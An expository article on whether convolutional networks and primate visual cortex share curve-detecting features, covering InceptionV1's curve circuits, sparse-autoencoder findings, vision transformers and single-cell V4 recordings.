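# Do brains and artificial neural networks share visual features? Curve detectors, visual cortex and the universality hypothesis

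## What would it mean for a brain and an artificial network to share a feature?

The visual cortex of monkeys contains nerve cells that respond to curved contours. Convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to sort photographs into categories such as "beagle" and "wall clock", contain numerical elements that also respond to curves. This response develops as the programs learn to name objects, without anyone instructing them to find curves. Researchers have asked whether brains and these programs share the same visual feature, and whether they build it in the same way. The universality hypothesis is the broader conjecture that different networks, perhaps including brains, learn analogous features and connect them in analogous ways. The answer depends largely on what counts as "the same", which takes some anatomy and engineering to explain.

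### Cells, receptive fields and tuning curves

A nerve cell signals by firing brief electrical pulses, and physiologists usually measure its response by counting the pulses over tens or hundreds of milliseconds after an image appears. The cell's receptive field is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can change that firing. A tuning curve plots the firing against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. The curve peaks at the cell's preferred angle, the one that makes it fire most, and a narrower curve means the cell responds to a smaller range of angles.

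The classic example comes from Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They recorded from 303 cells in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. Cells earlier in the visual pathway, in the retina and the thalamus (the relay between eye and cortex), have round receptive fields, with a centre where light excites the cell and a surround where light inhibits it, or the reverse. In 233 of the cortical cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called simple, the excitatory and inhibitory regions instead lay side by side with straight, parallel borders. A common type had a long excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. A slit of light that just filled the strip drove such a cell strongly, but turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut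 the response sharply or abolished it. Diffuse light had almost no effect because excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled.

The remaining 70 cells, the complex ones, were just as selective for orientation but far less selective for position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere across about 16 degrees of visual angle. This tolerance is an invariance, which means that the response stays nearly the same when the image changes in a particular way.

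Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a wiring scheme. If several thalamic cells have their centres in a row and all excite one cortical cell, that cell will respond best to a line along the row, as simple cells do. If several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly staggered positions excite one further cell, it will respond to the line wherever it falls, as complex cells do. They had no direct evidence for these connections and warned readers against taking the diagrams literally. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, later reported the same types in macaques. Of 272 cells, 25 were simple, 177 complex and 53 "hypercomplex", meaning that the response fell when a line extended past the end of the activating region, a property now called end-stopping. They still described the scheme of convergence from one type to the next as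 "possibly over-simplified".

### From V1 to IT

Primary visual cortex (V1) is the first cortical stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes this pathway, which runs from the retina through the thalamus, V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Each cortical area begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and activity specific to the image reaches much of IT roughly 100 milliseconds after light arrives at the eye. Recognition is hard because the same car produces a different pattern on the retina whenever its distance, angle or lighting changes. The pathway has to treat all these patterns as equivalent while still distinguishing them from the patterns other objects produce.

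Receptive fields grow along the route. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives typical widths of 0.1 to 1 degree in V1, 1.4 degrees in V2, 4.8 in V4 and 5.8 to 12 in IT, though studies collected by DiCarlo and colleagues put the IT average anywhere from 10 to about 25 degrees. The stimuli that drive cells also become more complex. V1 cells respond to short oriented edges, and some V2 cells to angles and crosses. V4, the area that matters most for curves, contains cells tuned to the curvature of part of an object's outline, and cells in IT appear to combine several such parts, according to the summary of the physiology in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026).

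The cortex is less orderly than this staircase suggests. Higher areas send many connections back to lower ones, and they also carry information about simple properties. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports brain scans of macaques watching striped patterns, in which the orientation of the stripes could be recovered from activity in every area from V1 to IT. "Edges first, objects last" is therefore a poor guide to what each area contains, although a scan pools the activity of many cells, so the result doesn't show that single IT cells behave like V1 cells.

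### Convolutional networks

An artificial network of this kind is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit computes one number from the outputs of the layer below:

r = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the outputs of earlier units (or, in the first layer, the brightness of pixels in three colour channels), the w's are weights, and b is a constant. An earlier unit excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Replacing any negative total with zero is called rectification, and is loosely comparable to a nerve cell being unable to fire fewer than zero pulses.

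A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of where its preferred pattern occurs. Researchers usually count the copies at all positions as one unit. Counted this way, InceptionV1, the 2014 network in which researchers have studied curve responses most closely, has around 10,000 units, according to the overview of the "Circuits" project in the online journal Distill. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest response within each small patch. The last layer has one unit per category.

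The weights come from training. Engineers show the network photographs, compare its output with each photograph's label, and use an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. The usual training set, ImageNet, holds over a million photographs in a thousand categories.

Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex partly by design. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces their architecture to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. He based it directly on Hubel and Wiesel's findings, alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells" named after simple and complex cells. Pooling makes units tolerant of small shifts, and stacking layers enlarges receptive fields, so both properties follow from the design. Lindsay concludes that a network should be tested as a model of vision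 by the matches that nobody engineered. Curve responses qualify because training alone determines which patterns the weights come to match.

### Features, circuits, superposition and universality

The vocabulary for this comparison comes largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group at OpenAI. The essay proposes studying networks unit by unit, much as a biologist studies cells, and makes three claims that it labels speculative.

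One is that features are the basic elements of a network. Formally, a feature is a number computed from the image, and a meaningful feature is one that tracks some property a person could name, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single unit carries it. In general it corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer:

f(image) = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₙrₙ

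A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Olah and colleagues also claim that one can read an algorithm off those weights. Their last claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The definition of a feature allows for combinations of units because many units have no single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elsewhere in the network, a unit that detects cars feeds into a layer where the car feature is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They believe that it saves units, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs if the two seldom appear together.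 Superposition also affects early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1 (2024)* applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of rarely active features, to a second-layer unit that earlier work had failed to classify. The method split the unit into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and edge-like patterns.

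Pairing one unit with one cell can miss a feature that both systems carry, if either of them spreads it over many elements. This could happen in the cortex, because DiCarlo and colleagues report that the typical IT cell responds to many different images and that object identity can be read only from the population of cells. Such broad responses are consistent with superposition but do not prove it.

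*Zoom In* discusses brains only briefly. It says that some features found in artificial networks, including curve detectors, are also believed to exist in biological ones, and that some neuroscientists had suggested another network feature, the high-low frequency detector, might later be found in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors (2021)*, from the same project, treats the discovery of curve detectors in animal visual cortex as settled. Even if it is, finding curve-selective elements in both brains and artificial networks doesn't show how much the two have in common.

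### Four meanings of "shared"

In the weakest sense, a brain and an artificial network share a feature if a cell in one and a unit in the other have similar tuning. For example, both might respond strongly to an arc in a certain orientation and much less to a straight line or a corner. This sense is the easiest to test and the easiest to satisfy by accident. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, whose responses would rise and fall together over most photographs although they detect different things. Similar responses are therefore weak evidence that a cell and a unit detect the same thing, unless the test includes images to which detectors of different features would respond differently.

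In a more demanding sense, a brain and a network would share a whole family of features. Curve detectors come in sets whose members respond to the same shape at different rotations, so each tuning curve is roughly a shifted copy of one common curve, f(θ − θₖ), with the preferred angles θₖ spread around the circle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports such a set in InceptionV1 and finds its responses largely indifferent to colour, brightness and texture. A brain would share the family if its curve cells also covered all orientations and ignored the same changes. In a large sample of units and cells, a single matching pair could be a coincidence, but a matching family with the same invariances is much less likely to occur by chance.

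None of this determines how either system computes the response. Hubel and Wiesel noticed this problem with simple cells. Light on an inhibitory flank might silence a cell because excitation from the thalamus is withdrawn or because other cells inhibit it, and the receptive field would look the same either way. A third sense of "shared" therefore requires that both systems build the feature from earlier features in the same way. In InceptionV1, a curve detector receives positive weights from smaller curve detectors of similar orientation, placed along the arc, and negative weights from those of opposing orientation. The cortical counterpart would be a V4 cell excited by cells tuned to short edges or small arcs at successive points along the curve.

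Evidence about how a feature is built is easy to get in a network, where anyone can print the weights, and hard to get in a brain. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024), in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, traced the V1 cells that project to small patches of V2 in macaques and imaged the orientation maps in both areas. The inputs to a single V2 orientation column covered a broad range of orientations, with a strong bias towards the column's own. This is evidence about construction, but it describes a population of inputs and is much less detailed than a table of weights. One early curve unit in InceptionV1 can also excite some later units and inhibit others, whereas in the cortex excitation and inhibition mostly come from separate types of cell. These types can differ in tuning as well. In V4, *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers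 excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations* found that inhibitory cells were selective mainly for the orientation of bars, while a considerable share of excitatory cells were also selective for the shape of contours. A sensible standard for shared construction would have to allow for such differences in hardware but still be strict enough that some pairs of features fail it.

In the strongest sense of sharing a feature, later stages also use it in the same way. Circle, spiral and three-dimensional-curvature detectors in InceptionV1 take input from its curve detectors, and a brain would match this if IT cells assembled larger shapes from the signals of curve cells in V4. Correlation is weak evidence for this, because a cell can carry information that no later cell uses. Intervention gives stronger evidence. In a network, researchers can edit the weights that leave a curve unit and check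 whether the circle detectors change as predicted. The nearest equivalent in an animal is to silence or stimulate cells and observe the effect on later cells or behaviour.

### The agreed case: edge filters

There is one feature on which most researchers accept a parallel. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges. For vertical stripes its weight at the point (x, y) is

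g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

where σ sets the size of the patch, λ the spacing of the stripes and φ their offset. The formula gives a fair description of the receptive field of a simple cell in V1, with its alternating excitatory and inhibitory strips. It also describes many of the weight grids that training produces in the first layer of a network. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, found Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors making up most of the first layer in every vision model they had examined, although those in InceptionV1 were messier than usual.

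Here the match goes beyond the tuning of single elements. Both systems have edge detectors at many orientations. The second layer of InceptionV1 contains "complex Gabor" units, which respond to an edge of a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. They add up the outputs of several first-layer Gabor units of similar orientation, including pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Hubel and Wiesel proposed similar wiring for complex cells, and in the network this wiring is visible in the weights.

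The parallel still has limits. Lindsay notes that detailed comparisons have found differences in orientation tuning between network units and real cells. Colour-contrast detectors are one of the two main kinds of unit in the networks' first layers, yet only 12 of the 177 complex cells in Hubel and Wiesel's macaques clearly preferred colour. The inputs also differ. A first-layer unit works directly on pixels, while a V1 cell receives signals that the retina and thalamus have already filtered through round, centre-surround fields. Edge filters thus meet the first two standards approximately and the third only in part. As for how the features are used, the third layer of InceptionV1 builds tiny curve detectors from short Gabor segments. Hassanpour and colleagues say that the circuit mechanisms that produce more complex receptive fields from simpler ones in the cortex have not yet been identified.

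## How does an artificial network detect curves?

The fifth layer of InceptionV1, called 3b for short, contains ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata and colleagues studied these units in *Curve Detectors*. They chose curves because arcs are easy to draw, because the units are only a few layers from the pixels, and because curves are a modest step beyond edges, which most researchers already accepted as features. Many still doubted that deeper units tracked nameable properties at all. Several of the tests focus on one unit, 3b:379, because they required a lot of manual work.

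### Optimised images and photographs

One test uses a program to generate an image, changing the pixels step by step to increase a unit's response. For the curve units, the result was always a curve, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded varied images. The curves had contrasting colours on either side and short perpendicular lines along them. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the response, so the test shows that curves cause the response and don't merely accompany some other cause. It reveals little about weak responses, which might have a different cause.

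Photographs fill that gap. Across ImageNet, the value that 3b:379 computes before rectification averages about −200, and it is positive in only about 11% of cases. Stronger responses become exponentially rarer. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images at each level of response:

- The strongest responses came from curves close to the preferred orientation.
- Weak responses came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise flawed.
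- Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and sometimes from curves about 45 degrees off.
- The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off, which means that the wrong curve actively inhibits the unit.

Many of the photographs at the top of this range show clocks, but 3b:379 was responding to the curves in them. To check whether it was a clock detector, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the output of each unit in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, which gives that unit's contribution to the response. They then turned the contributions into a picture, where they could see which parts of the photographs had driven 3b:379.

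Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses, taking a fixed number from each interval of 100 in response strength. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", which meant a curve more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation. The categories separated cleanly by response, although many images labelled "unrelated" or "opposing curve" also excited the unit. Pictures showing which parts of an image contributed to the response suggested that many of these images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because hours of looking at arcs had produced afterimages. That may well be right, but Cammarata did all the labelling alone, and the check relied on the same network that was being tested.

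Sampling equally from each band also makes strong responses look much more common than they are. Once Cammarata and colleagues corrected for frequency, the strong responses all but vanished from the graph. Most of the images that counted as curves now fell where the unit fired weakly or not at all. The article puts this down partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. It then uses a different measure, in which a response of size a counts in proportion to

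a · p(a)

where p(a) is how often that response occurs. A hundred responses of 10 therefore count as much as one response of 1,000. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The choice is reasonable, since later layers receive the size of a response and not just the fact that one occurred. But 55% is a share of total output, and a simple count of the occasions on which the unit fires would give curves a much smaller share.

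### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

To test whether the ten units form a family, Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that strongly excited one unit and rotated them. The unit's response fell smoothly, tracing a rough bell shape, and as one unit stopped firing the next one started. All ten therefore respond to rotated versions of the same thing. The researchers write that the units together span all orientations, but their plots show two large gaps and some smaller ones. They explain this partly by noting that layer 3b also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

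Photographs are not labelled with curvature, so the next test used simple drawings of arcs with known radius and orientation. The best drawings pushed units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. The drawings also confirmed that the units respond to curves regardless of colour and brightness, and showed that filling in the shape makes no difference either.

The units tolerated a wide range of radii, and they accepted a wider range of orientations when the arc was tightly curved. This is because a tight arc contains many directions, and some of them will be close to a unit's preferred orientation even when the arc as a whole is not. An arc of length L on a circle of radius R turns through L/R radians, so 60 pixels of arc turn through about 57 degrees on a circle of radius 60 but only about 14 degrees on a circle of radius 240.

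The label "curve detector" is imperfect because the units also respond to some straight edges and angles. Straight edges within a narrow band of orientations partly excite them, which makes some sense if a straight edge is seen as a curve of infinite radius. An angle excites a unit when either arm lies along the tangent of the preferred curve, and most strongly when both do. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains that a corner can touch an arc at both ends and run in the same direction there. When Cammarata and colleagues rounded an angle off in stages, the response rose at every stage. The units thus respond more strongly to curves than to the most similar shapes, but the difference is one of degree.

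Curve detectors are also fragile. Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn arc sometimes shifted their response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues found similar jumps in edge-detecting units as early as the second layer. The smooth, bell-shaped tuning is an average, and the response to a particular image can differ greatly from it.

Tuning plots can also mislead. Unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. But in photographs it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" describes it better.

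### The tangent algorithm

A second article, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), *Curve Circuits*, explains how the network computes these responses. The construction takes several layers:

1. Edge filters in the first two layers respond to short stretches of contour.
2. The third layer combines them into short lines and tiny curves. Some of its units respond to several nested arcs at once, which probably helps later units to tolerate different radii.
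3. The fourth layer, 3a, combines these into longer lines and "early" curve detectors. Like the tiny curves before them, these still respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees.
4. Layer 3b combines the lines and early curves into the ten full curve detectors, which no longer have that weak second response.

The last step works as follows. A unit in 3b at position p computes

r(p) = max(0, b + Σₐ Σ_d Wₐ(d) · rₐ(p + d))

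where a runs over the units in 3a and d over the 25 positions of a 5 × 5 grid around p. Every input unit a thus has its own small grid of weights, Wₐ. For an early curve detector with the same orientation as the 3b unit, the large positive weights in this grid lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero. The grid has the shape of the curve it serves to detect. In effect the 3b unit adds up evidence, at each point along the arc, for a piece of contour running in the direction of the tangent there. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. If an early detector is slightly tilted relative to the full one, its weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that matches its tilt, as Olah and colleagues point out.

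A toy example with invented weights shows how this separates curves from similar shapes. Suppose a unit should detect an arch, ∩, and receives input from line detectors at the arch's left side, top and right side. An arch has a rising line at the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line at the right, so each of these gets a weight of +1. A falling line at the left and a rising line at the right each get −1. All other weights are zero, and the constant b is −0.5.

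| Shape | Left | Top | Right | Total, with b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Corner (Λ) touching the arch's two sides | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flat line through the top | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cup (∪) passing through the two side points | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |

The corner's tip lies above the arch, so it misses the top point. The toy unit shares the real units' flaws, responding moderately to corners and weakly to straight lines.

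It also has a flaw that the real units mostly avoid. If the cup moves to the left until its rising side passes through the arch's left point, the total is +0.5 and the unit responds to the wrong shape. Unlike a line detector, an early curve detector can signal which way a contour bends, so inhibition from the opposite orientation would cancel this stray response. The same inhibition plausibly explains why the weak response to curves turned by 180 degrees disappears between 3a and 3b.

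To detect a curve bulging to the right instead of upwards, one turns the whole scheme by 90 degrees. The unit then needs a falling line at the top, a vertical one at the right and a rising one at the bottom. Writing W(θ, φ; d) for the weight from an early curve of orientation θ to a full curve of orientation φ, the rule is

W(θ + α, φ + α; R_α d) ≈ W(θ, φ; d)

where R_α rotates positions on the grid by the angle α. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show this for four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. They picked the four for their clean weights, so the other units probably follow the rule less neatly. In a related experiment, they trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly, but it still learned curve detectors. The designers had imposed the rotation, though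 not the curves.

The pruning study reached a similar conclusion by removing weights from a network while preserving the responses of one unit, conv4:53, to chosen images. The unit's responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on one shared set. This fits the idea that each orientation has its own template, which tolerates a range of radii, though the result concerns a single unit.

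The tangent account simplifies the network. Each published grid merges two successive steps, one that compresses the inputs into fewer channels and one that applies the 5 × 5 weights, and ignores the rectification between them. Many small weights also remain unexplained. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues more broadly that explanations of the form "a curve is built from line segments" are incomplete because they omit inhibition, when about half the weights in a typical network are negative. This criticism applies more to the popular summary of the curve circuit than to the description by Cammarata and colleagues, which includes inhibition between opposing curves. It is still a reason to doubt that listing a unit's excitatory parts explains its selectivity.

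### Building the circuit by hand

If the account is right, someone who understands it should be able to write working weights without training. Cammarata and colleagues tried this by reimplementing hundreds of units across five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the weights, according to Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written curve detectors' responses to drawn arcs approximated those of the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written detectors did not reproduce the learned ones' tolerance of varied colours and textures.

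*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, puts the original circuit at roughly 50,000 weights. It also reports that the researchers inserted the hand-written units into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance. This is a more demanding test than matching responses to drawn arcs, because the substitutes had to work with later layers that were trained with the original units.

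The experiment shows that the tangent algorithm is sufficient to produce curve detectors much like the real ones, but the learned network may also do other things. The detectors built with the algorithm lack the real ones' tolerance for colour and texture, which suggests that some of the unexplained weights matter. Curve detectors are also better understood than most of InceptionV1's units. According to the slides, only about 3,000 units, under a third, are quite well understood.

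### Curves spread over several units

All this work examined one unit at a time and left the gaps between preferred orientations partly unexplained. The sparse autoencoders in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, by Liv Gorton, later filled several of them. An autoencoder of this kind approximates the activity x of a layer as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a fixed pattern across the units and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total of the fᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero for any one image. Gorton trained such autoencoders on activity from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong responses, and allowed eight times as many patterns as there were units in the part of 3b that she studied.

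Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations that no single unit detected. The network already contained these detectors, spread over several units.

The double curve units are a related case. Gorton found that one of them, 3b:359, splits mainly into a left-hand curve, a right-hand curve and a remaining double curve. To test whether the remaining double curve was a real feature or a failure of the method, she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. The double curve shrank and the two single curves grew, which suggests that the unit combines two separate curve features. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers these findings as examples, not as a systematic survey. Still, they indicate that the layer distinguishes more orientations than the count of ten, which covers only the units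 that mostly carry one curve each.

How many does it distinguish? Perhaps the question has no good answer. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose authors include Cammarata, argue that the curve units and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous object. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder but switches whole groups of patterns on and off together, so that a single feature can have several dimensions. They gave each group 16 dimensions and found one that stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the activity m(θ) in this group traces a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

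m(θ) = Σ_k (a_k cos kθ + b_k sin kθ)

Here a_k and b_k are fixed patterns of activity, and k is the number of times a wave repeats in a full turn. Waves with k = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total.

A few such waves are enough to produce a curve detector at any angle. For a unit with preferred orientation θ₀, the equally weighted sum of the three waves is cos t + cos 2t + cos 3t, where t = θ − θ₀. This sum is 3 at the preferred orientation, falls to zero 45 degrees away, and never rises above 0.1 beyond that. Adding a slightly negative constant and rectifying the result leaves a single bump, much like the tuning of 3b:379. Changing θ₀ moves the bump to any angle, so ten or a hundred units could use the same six patterns.

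Conversely, any ring of units with overlapping bumps traces a closed loop, and broad bumps put most of its variance into the slowest waves. To some extent, then, the continuous object and the family of units are two descriptions of the same activity, and the method that found the loop was designed to find loops. However, Fel and colleagues compared their result with a random baseline, and the first three waves were far above it. Their description is also practical because it does not depend on how many pieces an autoencoder cuts the circle into. When comparing the network with a brain, the exact preferred angles of individual units therefore matter less than whether the whole population represents a curve's orientation in the same way.

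### Curves in a vision transformer

Many newer vision systems are transformers, not convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them through "attention", in which the image determines how much each patch affects the others, instead of a fixed 5 × 5 grid of weights. Researchers had already found curve detectors in other convolutional networks, but those share most of InceptionV1's design, so a transformer is a better test of whether curve detectors depend on convolution.

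*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers and had people annotate about 6,600 of the resulting features. The researchers found curve detectors in the second layer of one of the transformers, which had learned from labelled photographs. When they repeated the drawn-curve test from *Curve Detectors*, each feature responded at a specific angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles.

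This is good evidence that training can produce a family of curve features without convolution. It is less clear whether these features tolerate changes of position as InceptionV1's do, because many early features in these transformers depend on how the image lines up with the patch grid. For example, one detector of L-shaped corners responds when a corner is aligned with the grid but fails when the same corner straddles several patches. A tuning curve also does not show whether the transformer builds its curve features by the tangent rule. Cammarata and colleagues settled that for InceptionV1 by inspecting one fixed grid of weights, but this would not work for a transformer, because its attention changes with the image.

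## What do recordings from single cells show about curve selectivity in monkey V4?

Physiologists place an electrode next to a V4 cell, show the monkey images for an hour or two, and infer from the firing what the cell responds to. They can't read the cell's weights directly, as they could with an artificial neuron, so they can only discover preferences for the kinds of image they show. As studies of V4 have moved from gratings to isolated curves, closed shapes and photographs, descriptions of the cells have changed.

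### Rings, spokes and single curves

Early tests of V4 mostly used bars and gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. In *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and Cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex*, Gallant, Braun and Van Essen (1993) added polar gratings, which consist of concentric rings or radial spokes, and hyperbolic gratings, whose stripes bend away from a central cross. Of 118 V4 cells, 16% responded significantly more to polar or hyperbolic gratings than to parallel stripes, while only 8% significantly preferred parallel stripes. Rings were the most common preference among cells that favoured the new patterns. In *Neural Responses to Polar, Hyperbolic, and Cartesian Gratings in Area V4 of the Macaque Monkey*, Gallant, Connor and colleagues (1996) studied such gratings in 103 V4 cells of anaesthetised macaques.

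A preference for rings is weak evidence of curve selectivity. *Cartesian and non-Cartesian responses in LGN, V1, and V2 cells* reports that about 15% of cells in the thalamus, V1 and V2 also respond significantly more to concentric than to parallel gratings. Thalamic cells don't detect curves, but they may respond to concentric gratings because the rings match their round receptive fields. The balance of preferences does seem to differ in V4, because in V1 and V2 more cells preferred parallel gratings than concentric ones. Even so, a concentric grating fills the receptive field with many curves at once, so the response doesn't show which of them matter.

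In 1999 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor published a test with single pieces of contour, which Pasupathy (2006), in *Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain*, later summarised. They recorded from 152 V4 cells and used 156 stimuli, nearly all of them angles and curves that pointed in one of eight directions and came in three degrees of sharpness. Each appeared as a filled bulge, a notch or a bare outline. Roughly a third of the cells had one clear peak of response in this set. Three examples show how much the cells varied:

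- One cell responded to curves pointing right or to the lower right, and not to sharp angles.
- Another fired at up to 42 spikes per second to sharp angles pointing left or to the upper left, and less to smooth curves.
- A third responded strongly to many different angles and curves that contained an edge or line at about 75 degrees, which makes it an ordinary orientation cell.

Many cells responded equally to a curve and to the matching angle, and InceptionV1's curve units also respond to some angles. Tuning to edge orientation cannot explain the responses of the curve cell or the angle cell, because many stimuli that did not drive them contained the same edges as stimuli that did.

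### One fragment at one place on a shape

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, next tested whether such cells respond to the same fragments when they are part of a complete outline. They built 366 silhouettes from sharp points, convex curves (which bulge outwards) and concave curves (which dent inwards). Two awake monkeys looked at a small spot while the shapes appeared one at a time in the recorded cell's receptive field. Each shape was shown for half a second, usually five times.

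None of the 109 cells responded to just one kind of shape. One cell responded to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes, as long as they had a convex projection at the lower left. It responded most strongly when that projection was a sharp point and moderately when it was a medium curve, while the opposite side of the shape made little difference. Another cell responded to shapes with a dent on the right but not at all to a nearly identical shape with a bulge there.

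To describe this tuning, Pasupathy and Connor divided each outline into four to eight fragments and gave each fragment two numbers. One is its angular position θ around the shape's centre, where 0° is the right-hand side and 90° the top. The other is its curvature c. Raw curvature κ is the angle through which the contour turns per unit of length, and becomes infinite at a sharp corner, so they compressed it:

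c = 2 / (1 + e^(−aκ)) − 1

With a = 0.125, a sharp convex point has c = 1, a straight edge has c = 0, and concave fragments have negative values. The two discs in the set, with radii 0.75 and about 0.19 times the receptive field's radius, have c values of about 0.08 and 0.32, respectively.

The angular-position-and-curvature model predicts a cell's response r to a shape from these numbers:

r = k · maxₚ [ exp(−(θₚ − μ_θ)² / 2σ_θ²) · exp(−(cₚ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) ]

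Here p indexes the fragments of the shape, and θₚ and cₚ are the position and curvature of fragment p. The cell's preferred position and curvature are μ_θ and μ_c. The widths σ_θ and σ_c set how quickly the response falls away from those values, and k is the largest response possible in the model. Each exponential is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the preferred value and about 0.61 one width away. The model multiplies the two Gaussians, so a fragment needs both the right position and the right curvature to produce a strong response. Only the fragment with the largest product determines the predicted response.

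For the lower-left cell, the best fit was μ_θ = 229.6°, σ_θ = 26.7°, μ_c = 1.0 and σ_c = 0.42. One effective shape had three sharp points, at 0°, 135° and 225°, with shallow dents between them. The point at 225° is 4.6° from the preferred position, so its position term is exp(−4.6² / (2 × 26.7²)) ≈ 0.99. Its curvature term is exactly 1, and the prediction is 0.99k. Every other fragment yields less than 0.01k. The next table shows what the model predicts when other fragments are in the same position, assuming that no fragment elsewhere yields a higher value.

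| Fragment at 225° | c | Curvature term | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp point | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.99k |
| Medium convex curve | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83k |
| Broad convex curve | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16k |
| Concave curve | −0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01k |

These predictions correlated with the cell's recorded responses at 0.70. The main error was that the model predicted strong responses to some shapes with a sharp point at the lower left that barely drove the cell. In those shapes, the next fragment anticlockwise, at the bottom, bulged outwards. Pasupathy and Connor therefore added two more Gaussian terms, for the curvatures of the fragments on either side, which raised the correlation to 0.82. The cell's preferred curvature for the anticlockwise neighbour was −0.15, with a width of 0.21, so a broad convex neighbour (c = 0.2) cuts the prediction to about a quarter.

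### How good is the description?

The lower-left cell was one of the best cases. Across all 109 cells, the median correlation was 0.46 for the simple model and 0.57 for the extended one, so even the extended model explained only about a third of the variance in the responses. Much of the rest was noise, because each response was averaged over just five presentations. Pasupathy and Connor estimated that noise made up 42% of the variance. If so, the extended model captures about 55% of the variance that any model could explain. When they fitted it to two-thirds of the shapes and predicted responses to the remaining third, the median correlation was 0.48. Models based on the orientation of edges, or of the whole shape, had median correlations below 0.3.

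The sample was biased toward cells that respond to shape. Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 cells, often skipped those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of bars, and kept 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars. The 109 are those they could record from for long enough to test. They warn that an unbiased sample would contain many cells tuned to straight orientation. The study therefore shows what shape-sensitive V4 cells respond to, but not how common they are.

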